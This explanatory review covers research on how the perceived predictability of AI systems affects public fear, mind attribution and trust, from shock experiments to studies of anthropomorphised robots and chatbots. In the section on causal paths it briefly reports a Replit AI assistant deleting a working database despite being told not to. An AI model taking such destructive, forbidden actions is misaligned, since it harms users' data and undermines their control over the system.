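# How the perceived predictability of AI systems shapes public fear and trust

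## What do predictability, mind attribution, fear and trust mean here?

The perceived predictability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how well a person feels they can foresee what it will do. Researchers study it because it seems to affect whether people fear AI systems, see a mind in them and trust them. Research on chatbots and on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, draws on two older fields. From the 1980s, as automatic equipment spread through cockpits and factories, engineers studied why operators trusted some of it too much and some of it too little. Social psychologists studied when people credit cars, robots and gods with thoughts and feelings. Several key terms in the newer research have more than one meaning.

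### Perceived and actual predictability

Perceived predictability is a person's feeling that they know what an AI system will do. Someone who has used a chatbot for a month, for example, may feel sure that it will refuse to diagnose a rash. Actual predictability is how often such predictions are correct. To measure it, a researcher has to test the person, for example by asking them to write down what the chatbot will do with twenty new requests and counting the correct predictions. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire for perceived predictability and found that it can differ from actual predictability. They compare this to a result from education research, in which students in classes that demanded active work learned more than students at lectures but felt that they had learned less. Fear and trust presumably respond to perceived predictability,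 since few people ever have their predictions scored.

A system can be hard to predict because a person has seen too little of it. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks with more observation. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, so it remains however long someone watches. For example, a few hundred rolls of an unfamiliar die would show whether it is loaded, but if the die is fair, they wouldn't help anyone predict the next roll.

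A chatbot presents both kinds. A new user does not know whether it will help with drafting a will, but can find out by asking. If the user asks it twice to suggest a name for a bakery, it may well give two different names. This is because the language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this inconsistency by running an agent on the same task many times. If the agent succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

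How random a system seems also depends on what people are trying to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a marketing speech written by a language model. The people who request it want wording they could not have thought of themselves, but they also want to know beforehand that the speech will follow the outline and contain nothing offensive. A lay person interviewed by Schuff and colleagues made a similar distinction, saying they would trust a randomly behaving system only if it was "controlled random", like a program that picks from a fixed set of pictures.

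### Accuracy, control and transparency

A system can be predictably wrong. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. If a credit-scoring model makes most of its errors on one group of applicants, a loan officer who knows this can tell which scores to use. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can forecast it. Another's follows no simple pattern related to bends or fog, and may follow none at all.

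Conversely, a system can usually be right while its errors remain unpredictable. Suppose a medical chatbot answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and its errors fall at random. Anyone who predicts that a given answer will be correct will usually be right, but nobody can tell in advance which five answers need checking.

Engineers sometimes use "predictability" more narrowly. Rabanser and colleagues and the review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) use it to mean that a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Such a match would help users forecast errors, but it does not show that they can do so.

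Control is the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions or correct its behaviour, and perceived control is how able a person feels to do so. Control is different from predictability. A passenger in a driverless taxi that takes the same route every day can predict the journey, but cannot control it without a stop button. If lane-keeping software twitches the steering at random, the driver can overrule it with the wheel but cannot predict the next twitch. In practice, an experiment meant to change one of them can easily change the other, because people usually need some idea of what is coming to step in at the right moment.

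Transparency, meaning how much people can see of a system's workings, also differs from predictability. If a developer publishes the numbers inside a language model, an engineer can read them all and still fail to foresee its next reply. Most people know what a pocket calculator will do without understanding its circuits. Explanations also tend to come after the event, so a full account of why a delivery robot lost a parcel may satisfy the customer even if nobody could have foreseen the loss.

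### Mind attribution

Mind attribution is the judgement that something can think, intend or feel, whether or not it can. For example, a user who believes that a chatbot "wanted" to please her is attributing a mind to it. Anthropomorphism is broader and means attributing human characteristics, including a mind, to things that are not human.

Much of the research divides mind attribution into experience and agency, following *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to the researchers' website compared 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey used a single question, such as whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgements. The researchers averaged each character's scores on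 each capacity and found two clusters of capacities whose scores rose and fell together across the characters. Experience, the attributed capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain and joy. Agency, the attributed capacity to plan, decide and act, included self-control, memory, planning and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience, while the robot had moderate agency and little experience, according to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026).

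Agency and experience correlated with different moral reactions. The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). They expected harming a character to be more painful for them the more experience they saw in it (0.85, against 0.26 for agency).

People see today's chatbots much as they saw the robot. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged 59 for capacities such as planning and reasoning, and 12 for feelings such as fear and happiness. Research reviewed in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* suggests that perceptions vary somewhat between products, and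 that people attribute slightly more experience to companion apps such as Replika.

Researchers still dispute whether two is the right number of dimensions. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) repeated the 2007 survey and got the same result, but objected to its method. They argued that comparing many characters on one capacity shows how people tell beings apart, but may show little about which capacities people think belong together. They therefore had each participant rate one being, or two in one study, on 40 capacities. The ratings formed three clusters, which they named body (hunger, pain), heart (pride, guilt, telling right from wrong) and mind (remembering, seeing, making choices). Capacities that had been grouped as agency in the earlier survey were now split, with self-restraint under heart and memory under mind.

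*Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022) found a single dimension running from rocks to adult humans. The student participants each rated at least 40 entities, which left time for only a few capacities, and a short list of capacities makes further dimensions less likely to appear. The result also conflicts less with the 2007 survey than it seems to, since experience accounted for 88% of the variance there and agency for only 8%. The number of dimensions may also depend on culture. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* (Willard and McNamara, 2019) found the usual two dimensions in North American samples and a third, about social relationships, in Fiji.

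*Perceived AGI* (2026) treats the number of dimensions in mind attribution as unsettled, which seems fair. Dividing it into agency and experience is still useful for AI, because the two can be associated with opposite reactions. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience took slightly less.

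### Fear, perceived threat and concern

Fear is an emotion people feel when danger seems near, often with a racing heart. A passenger feels it when a driverless taxi swerves towards a barrier. Perceived threat is a judgement that AI may harm oneself, other people or what makes humans distinctive. A translator who works out that she will lose half her income to software perceives a threat, but she may be calm about it.

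Surveys mostly measure whether people judge AI to be dangerous. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) cites a representative 2021 survey in which 51% of American adults thought that AI might harm them personally and 69% thought that it might harm people in the United States. In 2023, 48% agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. We cannot tell from these answers how many respondents were frightened.

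"Concern", which many polls use, is an even looser term. Rabanser and colleagues cite a study by the AI company Anthropic of more than 80,000 people around the world, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability. This included hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), other inaccuracies and the work of checking for them. Someone tired of checking a chatbot's references is concerned about errors they cannot foresee but may not be afraid of them, so figures like this are poor evidence that unpredictability frightens people.

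### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust differs from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. A doctor may trust a diagnostic program but have no time to consult it, while her colleague may distrust it but follow it because the hospital insists.

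Studies that measure only reported trust or only behaviour can therefore mislead. Colombatto and colleagues measured both and found a correlation of 0.58 between the trust people reported in ChatGPT for the task and the share of its conflicting advice they accepted. This is a strong link by the standards of psychology, but each measure leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the other unexplained. Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, used a measure between the two, asking 1,077 Americans how much of an imaginary $1,000 they would give another player who might or might not return some of it. Calling that player a robot or an AI made no difference to the amounts.

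Predictability was central to theories of trust long before chatbots. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, writing about close relationships in 1985, argued that trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Early models of trust in machines also began with reliability and predictability, according to a review by Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. Lee and See built on this work and grouped the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does, and how predictably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). A user might trust a chatbot because its summaries have been good so far, because she knows it draws only on documents she supplied, or because she believes its developer means it to serve her. Predictability alone doesn't guarantee trust, since a user who can predict that a chatbot will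 praise every poem has good reason to discount its praise.

Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system and its operators that make it reasonable to trust the system. Jacovi and colleagues argue that it always concerns a particular "contract", so a chatbot may be trustworthy for correcting grammar but not for citing court cases. In their account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of a user who trusts a model's predictions because its interface looks polished. A rich developer may well pay for both a good interface and good predictions, in which case the user will never be disappointed. The user's trust is still unwarranted, because it would stay the same if someone made the predictions worse. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model worse or better, and measuring it again.

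The same paper argues that trust requires risk, and that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. By that standard, the task in the ChatGPT study, judging which of two countries has the larger or smaller population, is a weak test of trust.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how trustworthy the system is. Too much trust in a system's abilities leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for instance, failed to notice that its automatic navigation system was faulty, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as in algorithm aversion, which means avoiding an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even where it outperforms the human alternative. For example, a patient might give up a symptom-checking app after one mistake and turn to a friend who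 is wrong more often. Trust can also be at the right level by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for trust that is appropriate without being warranted, and the user with the polished interface has this kind of trust until the model gets worse.

### The causal paths

Unpredictability may frighten people directly. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a working database despite being told not to. An event like that could alarm a user who has no view on whether the program has a mind.

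Unpredictability may also lead people to see a mind in something. Waytz, Gray and colleagues observe in *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) that a car seems mindless when it responds predictably but may seem to have a mind of its own when it lurches forward under braking. They attribute this to effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. People can readily explain behaviour that otherwise makes no sense by attributing it to intentions and desires.

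Seeing a mind in an AI system may then lead people to fear or trust it, perhaps depending on whether they see agency or experience in it and on what they think it intends. Fear and mind attribution may also affect how predictable a system seems. A frightened person may judge a system less predictable than a calm person would, and someone who has decided that a chatbot "wants" to please may feel better able to predict its answers. Researchers cannot separate these possibilities with a survey that measures everything at once, but they can run experiments that change how predictably a system behaves and then look for changes in fear, mind attribution or trust.

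## Why does unpredictability frighten people?

Psychologists have studied unpredictability for decades by varying how predictable electric shocks are. They use shocks because nearly everyone dislikes them and researchers can control when they come. The experiments suggest that unpredictability makes people more anxious when they expect something bad enough and cannot tell when they are safe. Whether an unpredictable AI system has the same effect depends on how closely its surprises resemble shocks.

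### Predictable and unpredictable shocks

In *Anxious Responses to Predictable and Unpredictable Aversive Events*, Grillon, Baas and colleagues (2004) put 72 volunteers through three kinds of two-minute period. In the no-threat periods, no shock would come. In the predictable periods, a shock could come only while a coloured shape was on the screen, and in the unpredictable periods it could come at any time. A message on the screen always showed which rule applied. The predictable and unpredictable periods each contained two shocks, so they differed in when people could expect a shock. Half of the volunteers faced blasts of air to the throat instead of shocks.

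To measure anxiety, the researchers played sudden bursts of noise through headphones and recorded how strongly people blinked, because anxious people startle more. In the shock group, blinks between the shapes were weakest in the no-threat periods, stronger in the predictable ones and strongest in the unpredictable ones. The volunteers' ratings of their anxiety followed the same order. In the air group, people also startled more under the threat of a blast, but unpredictable threats had no more effect than predictable ones.

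The volunteers rated the unpleasantness of the air at 1.8 on a five-point scale, and that of the shocks at 2.8. Grillon and colleagues concluded that unpredictability increases anxiety only when people sufficiently fear what is coming. They also said the effect may require pain or the expectation of pain.

Their explanation draws on the safety-signal hypothesis, which Seligman and Binik proposed in 1977. If a shape appears before every shock, its absence means no shock is coming, and people can relax. Without a warning, they can't tell when they are safe, so they stay on guard throughout. The hypothesis explains how the same number of shocks can cause more anxiety when they are unpredictable, but people do not relax completely when they know they are safe. In the predictable periods, even when no shape was on the screen, the volunteers startled more than in the no-threat periods.

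Earlier evidence was mixed. A review of experiments from before the 1980s concluded that predictable danger aroused people more than unpredictable danger, and several later experiments with loud noises, disturbing pictures or air rich in carbon dioxide found no difference. Results also depend on the measure, since in the 2004 experiment sweating and heart rate rose under threat but, unlike the startle reflex, did not differ between unpredictable and predictable shocks.

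The basic result for shocks has held up. In *Transdiagnostic physiological correlates of unpredictable threat anticipation*, Carsten, Härpfer and colleagues (2026) used a version of the experiment in which a countdown announced the predictable shocks. Their 158 participants included people with phobias, social anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and people with none of these conditions. Startle responses and anxiety ratings were again highest when shocks were unpredictable, lower when they were predictable and lowest when there was no threat.

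### How much uncertainty is most stressful?

These experiments compare a shock that people can foresee with one that they cannot. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) studied the degrees of predictability in between. On each of 320 trials, 45 participants saw one of two rocks on a screen and guessed whether a snake was under it. Whenever a snake appeared, they received a painful shock to the hand. A correct guess earned five pence but could not prevent the shock.

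The chance of a snake under a given rock changed every 26 to 38 trials without warning, so people had to keep learning the odds. They rated their stress 65 times. The researchers used each person's guesses to estimate how likely that person thought a shock was at any moment. Stress rose with uncertainty, which was greatest when people thought the chance of a shock was 50%.

Information theory measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome in bits. If the probability of a shock is *p*, the uncertainty is:

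*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

At a probability of 50%, each half of the formula equals 0.5, for a total of 1 bit. At 90%, the halves equal about 0.14 and 0.33, for a total of 0.47 bits. de Berker and colleagues used a simpler measure, *p* × (1 − *p*), which also peaks at 50%. The table gives both measures for the probabilities in their experiment.

| Chance of a shock | Uncertainty in bits | *p* × (1 − *p*) |
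|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Someone with a 90% chance of a shock can expect almost twice as many shocks as someone with a 50% chance, but has less than half the uncertainty. A more likely shock can therefore be less stressful. But uncertainty was only part of the explanation, since people also reported more stress after receiving more shocks.

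Stress followed perceived rather than actual predictability, as people's estimated beliefs about their chances predicted their stress ratings better than the true odds did. Stress also followed aleatory uncertainty (randomness) more closely than it followed people's doubts about what the odds were or how fast the odds were changing. The evidence for this is weaker, because the model based on aleatory uncertainty was the best of four for only about 41% of participants. If this finding applies to AI, new users may find it less stressful to know little about a chatbot than to believe its next answer will be random.

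The participants' pupils and sweating also responded to uncertainty. Participants whose reported stress followed the uncertainty more closely made better guesses (a correlation of 0.37), and the researchers take this as a sign that stress helps people learn in dangerous surroundings. The correlation would also arise if people who were better at learning the odds knew better when to worry.

### Why perceived control helps

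Rats show weaker stress responses to shocks when they can predict or control the timing. In people, merely believing they have control can be enough. Around 1970, the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed volunteers to bursts of loud noise and gave some of them a button that would stop it, but asked them not to press it unless they had to. Hardly anyone pressed it, yet those with the button persisted longer at difficult puzzles afterwards than those without one. The button did not help them foresee the noise, so perceived control seems to help even when it does not make events more predictable.

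A likely reason is that control limits how bad things can get. A person who can stop a noise does not need to know when the next burst will come, because she can end it if it becomes unbearable. Similarly, if an office worker can undo every change an AI agent makes to a document, the edits may be as hard to predict as ever, but none of them can do lasting damage. If the agent can also send emails on her behalf, she loses that protection, because she cannot take back a message that a client has read.

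### Intolerance of uncertainty

People differ in how well they cope with not knowing. *Fearing the unknown* (Carleton, Norton and Asmundson, 2007) defines intolerance of uncertainty as the tendency to find the possibility of a negative event unacceptable, however improbable the event is. The paper also shortens a questionnaire that measures this tendency from 27 statements to 12, including "Unforeseen events upset me greatly". Seven concern worry about the future (prospective anxiety), and five concern being unable to act when things are unclear (inhibitory anxiety).

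A 1% chance of disaster carries only 0.08 bits of uncertainty in the mathematical sense, because the disaster will almost certainly not happen. Someone with a high intolerance of uncertainty may still find that 1% unbearable, so this trait differs from sensitivity to mathematical uncertainty. Two people could agree that an AI system has a very small chance of causing a catastrophe, yet only one of them might lose sleep over it.

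Carleton (2016) describes the trait as an inability to endure the distress of lacking important information, and distinguishes it from fear of the unknown. *Fear of the unknown (2016)* develops the idea that this fear may be fundamental and underlie anxiety in general. The paper is deliberately provocative, and the strongest form of its idea is hard to reconcile with the experiment with blasts of air. If the unknown were frightening in its own right, the unpredictable blasts should have made people more anxious than the predictable ones, but they did not.

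It is also possible that the questionnaire measures general anxiety rather than a particular sensitivity to unpredictability. In the study by Carsten and colleagues, people who scored higher on intolerance of uncertainty reported more anxiety in every condition, including the one with no shocks. If the trait were mainly a sensitivity to unpredictability, the difference between high and low scorers should have been largest in the unpredictable condition.

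### Dread and the unknown

Volunteers in a laboratory know what a shock feels like, but most people judge technologies such as nuclear power without having been harmed by them. In his 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised research on these judgements, in which members of the public rated dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new each was and whether it could kill many people at once. Hazards that scored high on one characteristic tended to score high on certain others, so the ratings largely reduced to two factors.

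Slovic's "dread" factor combines a feeling of dread with lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other factor, "unknown", covers hazards that are new, unobservable, poorly understood by scientists or slow to cause harm. Microwave ovens scored high on the unknown factor but low on dread, while accidents at nuclear reactors scored high on both.

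The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. The unknown factor was less closely related to both. This fits the shock experiments, in which unpredictability mattered only when people disliked what was coming. It also suggests that a technology can be very mysterious without frightening many people. But the analysis compared hazards' average ratings, so it shows why the public fears reactors more than microwave ovens, not why one person fears reactors more than her neighbour does.

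AI is hard to place on these two factors because the word covers so many things. A program that suggests recipes is like a microwave oven in that few users know how it works and few have reason to dread it. Software that selects targets for a missile is also hard to observe, but it can kill people who have no control over it. Answers to survey questions about the risks of "AI" presumably depend on which of these the respondents have in mind.

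### When should an unpredictable AI be frightening?

People in a shock experiment know that the surprise will be unpleasant, but an AI system's surprises may be welcome, as when someone wants original wording for a speech. One person Schuff and colleagues interviewed said that AI should be "just unpredictable enough", as in a racing game where players cannot tell whether their rival is a human or a bot. A rival that braked at the same point on every lap would be dull to race against.

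Experiments on uncertainty about pleasant events have less clear results than those on shocks. *From Uncertainty to Anxiety* cites a study in which uncertain timing had no evident effect on the startle reflex while people waited for positive or neutral pictures. But the study also found that the effect of uncertain timing did not depend on how pleasant or unpleasant the pictures were, so it is weak evidence that uncertainty matters only for bad events.

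The research on shocks, control and dread suggests that an unpredictable AI system should frighten people only when it could do serious harm. A music app that plays an odd song wastes three minutes of the listener's time, while an agent with access to her savings could lose them. She should also be more frightened if she cannot stop the system or reverse what it does. By the logic of safety signals, an agent that asked for approval before each payment would frighten her less than one that paid without asking, because she would know that no money could leave her account between requests.

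High stakes do not always make people warier of AI, however. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned 1,491 American adults to read about advances either in AI or in other science. Each person read about language, medicine and dating. People trusted the AI advances less overall, but the gap was smallest in medicine, where the text described a program that detects cervical cancer from images. A mistake by such a program could be fatal, but it could also catch deadly cancers that doctors would miss.

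The experiment therefore shows that when AI is used where the consequences are serious, its benefits can offset some of the mistrust. Its outcome was trust rather than fear, and it did not vary how predictable the programs seemed, so it does not show that people are calm about unpredictable medical AI. Fear was the main explanation for lower trust in AI for language, where the text was about the models behind ChatGPT, while excitement was the main explanation in medicine.

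Possible ill intent should make unpredictability even more frightening. People can plan for the average outcome when surprises happen by chance, but an enemy can time a surprise to do the most damage, so they have to plan for the worst. Someone who thinks that an AI system, or the company running it, may be working against them therefore has reason to fear even rare surprises. We cannot estimate the size of this effect from the shock experiments, because the volunteers had agreed to take part, had tried the shocks beforehand and had no reason to think that the researchers wished them harm.

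### Surveys of AI anxiety

Several recent surveys have measured intolerance of uncertainty and fear of AI in the same people. *From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari et al., 2026) analyzed survey answers from 1,849 young adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine, collected in July 2023. The questions about fear included some about robots that make their own decisions. Participants with more prospective or inhibitory anxiety were more afraid of robots and AI.

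The survey also measured locus of control, which is how far people believe that they, rather than fate or other people, determine what happens to them. Locus of control had no direct link with fear of AI, but this is weak evidence against the importance of control. The survey measured belief in outside forces with only two statements, and answers to them agreed poorly with each other (a reliability of 0.45, where researchers usually want at least 0.7). Someone can also feel in charge of her own life without believing that she could stop a robot.

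*Self-Concept Clarity and AI Anxiety in Graduate Students (2026)* reports a larger difference. Among 2,176 graduate students in central China, those with a high intolerance of uncertainty averaged 3.78 on a seven-point scale of AI anxiety, compared with 2.39 for those with a low intolerance. But 14 of the scale's 21 statements have little to do with how AI systems behave: eight are about learning to use AI and six are about losing jobs to it. A student who struggles with uncertainty could score high because she does not know whether she will have a career, even if she finds chatbots predictable.

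Both surveys are correlational, and both papers caution against inferring cause and effect from them. General anxiousness could explain much of the pattern. In the Chinese sample, intolerance of uncertainty had a correlation of 0.61 with ordinary stress, and a person who worries about most things will probably worry about AI too. It is also unclear which comes first. *Intolerance of Uncertainty and Future Anxiety (2026)*, a study of Turkish adults, treats intolerance of uncertainty as leading to AI anxiety, which then leads to anxiety about the future. But months of alarming news about AI might equally make people less tolerant of uncertainty.

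Researchers could settle more of this by giving people an AI agent that controls something they care about, such as part of their payment for taking part, and varying whether it warns them before acting. If the safety-signal hypothesis applies to AI, people who get no warning should be more anxious, even when both agents make the same number of harmful mistakes. Giving some of them a stop button would show how much perceived control reduces that anxiety.

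## Do people see a mind in a machine because it is unpredictable?

In experiments, people attribute more of a mind to gadgets and robots that behave unpredictably. Unpredictable machines do not always frighten people. Someone whose laptop crashes just before a presentation, for example, may swear at it as though it had crashed on purpose. It is less clear that unpredictability is why people see a mind in chatbots, because chatbots also write like people.

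### The three-factor theory

In 1757 the philosopher David Hume wrote that all people tend to think of other beings as like themselves. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On Seeing Human*, argued that this tendency varies with circumstances and proposed three factors that strengthen it: available knowledge of humans, the wish for company, and the wish to understand and predict how other things behave (effectance motivation).

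People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things, especially things that resemble a person. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists a humanlike shape, a voice, gestures and seeming to belong to the user's own group as features that lead people to anthropomorphise robots. Knowing how a thing works should make them less likely to anthropomorphise it. *Mirages* (2023), a paper on dialogue systems, describes the theory that anthropomorphism may be a default that people correct as they learn more.

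The wish for company matters because people who lack human contact may look for it elsewhere. In *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), people who were lonely, or whom the researchers had made to feel lonely, were more inclined to anthropomorphise or to believe in God. The gadgets in this research included Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that runs away so that its owner has to get out of bed. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* found the link with loneliness again in 178 people. It also found that people anthropomorphised less after being reminded of a close, supportive relationship.

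Unpredictability plays a role through effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict something. This wish should be stronger when the thing's behaviour puzzles people or when a wrong prediction would have bad consequences for them. The other two factors can operate without any surprise. For example, a lonely person might see a companion in an alarm clock that rings at seven every morning.

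### From surprise to intention

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has always crossed the kitchen in straight lines, but one day it keeps returning to the same corner. Its owner wants to know what it will do next, but she can no longer tell. She knows nothing about its sensors, so she has no mechanical explanation. But she is used to explaining people's behaviour by what they want and believe, and she can explain the vacuum cleaner's in the same way, by saying it "thinks" the corner is dirty. She can then predict that it will stop once she has wiped the floor.

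In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, a person treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The method can work for things without minds. A chess player can often guess a program's next move by assuming that it wants to win, even if she doesn't know how it calculates.

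People readily see minds in inanimate objects. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 30 people a film of geometric shapes moving around a screen, and all but one described it as a human drama. Heider later wrote that the film was chaotic when viewed as mere movement but became a coherent story once viewers gave the shapes motives.

Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, suggests several reasons why attributing motives to things helps people make sense of them, and these may all operate together. A motive ties separate movements into a pattern, and people look harder for patterns when they lack control. In one set of studies, people made to feel a lack of control later saw more trends in the stock market and more objects in pictures of fuzzy dots. Knowing what someone wants also narrows down what she will do. Finally, people can use their own mind,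 which is always at hand, as a rough model for anything they do not understand.

### Experiments with gadgets and robots

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested the role of effectance motivation in several ways. In one study, people rated how often their computers malfunctioned and how much the computers seemed to have minds. People who reported more malfunctions also saw more of a mind in their computers. This is only a correlation, and people who already think of their computers as spiteful may remember more crashes. Some malfunctions are also predictable, as when a computer freezes every time its owner opens a large file.

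In three further studies, the researchers varied whether gadgets and robots worked predictably, and in all three, participants attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. According to *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, participants judged the gadgets from descriptions of how they performed. People may respond differently to an erratic device after living with one for a month.

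People often say that a car has "a mind of its own" without meaning it. To test whether such talk is only a figure of speech, the researchers scanned participants' brains while they judged the gadgets. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in regions that people use to think about others' mental states. In *Are You Looking at Me*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, Epley says that seeing a mind in a gadget "may not be mere metaphor". The scans partly support him, but they cannot establish that anyone believed a gadget had a mind, because these regions are also active in other kinds of thought, such as remembering one's own past.

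The same article suggests another explanation. Erratic behaviour may simply look human, so people could see a mind in an unpredictable gadget without particularly wanting to understand it. In another study by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, participants watched videos of a robot, and a randomly chosen group was paid to predict what it would do. The paid group anthropomorphised the robot more. The payment changed how much people wanted to predict the robot without making it more erratic, so this is better evidence for effectance motivation than the comparisons between gadgets. Paid participants may also have watched more closely, although close attention could be part of how wanting to predict something leads people to see a mind in it.

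### Does seeing a mind make a machine more predictable?

If people anthropomorphise to understand things, they should feel they understand them better afterwards. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues showed participants short films of four subjects: moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. Participants wrote about two of them in human terms and about the other two objectively. After writing about each subject, they rated how well they understood it and could predict its behaviour. They gave higher ratings to the subjects they had described in human terms.

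These ratings measure perceived predictability. The researchers did not establish whether participants' predictions were any more accurate, and Waytz leaves open whether anthropomorphising a chess computer would help anyone beat it. The owner of the vacuum cleaner could easily be wrong. If a faulty sensor keeps sending it back to the corner, wiping the floor won't help, but until she tries, she will feel that she understands the problem. Waytz also describes research in which people who had read about the stock market in human terms became more confident that its trends would continue, a confidence that could lose an investor money.

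Unpredictability may therefore lead people to see a mind in a machine, which then makes the machine seem more predictable. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* also concludes that the relationship may run in both directions. This makes surveys hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot puzzles its users at first, and the most puzzled decide it has moods. By the time a researcher questions them, they may find it no more unpredictable than other users do. The survey would then show no link between unpredictability and seeing a mind, even though the chatbot's early unpredictability had led those users to see one.

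### Lack of control and bad outcomes

Lacking control over something may also lead people to see a mind in it. In a 2003 study by Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson, participants described marbles that an electromagnet moved around. Those who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those who did not control it did so significantly more often. Waytz explains the difference by arguing that people who controlled the magnet could predict the movements and did not need another cause. But control alone might have produced the difference. A third group could settle this if its members saw each movement announced in advance but could not influence the marbles. If they spoke of intentions as rarely as the people who controlled the magnet, predictability alone would explain the result.

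Some evidence suggests that lack of control matters independently. Waytz and colleagues cite studies in which people who had dwelt on times when they lacked control became more likely to believe in a God who plans and intends, even though they had no puzzling object to explain. In a 2008 study, participants watched a video of two dogs and anthropomorphised the one that moved less predictably more. Participants with a strong general desire for control anthropomorphised both dogs more than other participants did.

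Bad outcomes can also lead people to see a mind in a machine. When people played games for money against an unknown partner, losses and unfair offers made them more likely to think that they were playing against an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer. Waytz and colleagues think this is because people search harder for the causes of bad events. That fits their theory, but it complicates the evidence from malfunctioning computers, because a malfunction is unpleasant as well as surprising. It also means that a perfectly predictable machine might seem to have intentions. For example, a customer may come to feel that a program is deliberately working against her if it rejects every refund she asks for.

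### Why did people accept an unpredictable robot?

In a 2011 study, Friederike Eyssel, Dieta Kuchenbrandt and Simon Bobinger told some participants that they would meet a robot whose behaviour was either predictable or unpredictable, while others expected no meeting. Participants who expected to meet the unpredictable robot anthropomorphised it more and were also more accepting of it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people feared what they cannot predict and wanted to keep away from it.

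Seeing a mind in the robot may have made it more familiar and so more acceptable, or an unpredictable robot may have sounded more interesting. The participants had little reason to expect harm, so the result is not evidence that people would accept an unpredictable robot that could injure them.

The participants were also judging a robot they had not yet interacted with. In Bartneck and Mubin's *Do as I Say*, 23 people took part in an experiment with a predictable and an unpredictable robot, and predictable behaviour made them more patient. The sample is small, and patience is not the same as acceptance. But both results could be true if people are curious about an unpredictable robot beforehand and find it tiresome once they have to work with it.

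### Is similarity a better explanation?

People may see a mind in a machine because it resembles them, whether or not they can predict it. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, found evidence for this in four studies of people, animals, robots and animations. Participants attributed more mental states to those that moved at about human speed than to those that moved faster or slower, although a slow robot is no harder to predict than one that moves at walking pace, and is probably easier.

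Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, compared similarity and unpredictability as explanations for why people see a mind in a robot. People should see more of a mind in a robot that moves in time with them than in one that does not if similarity matters more, and less if unpredictability does.

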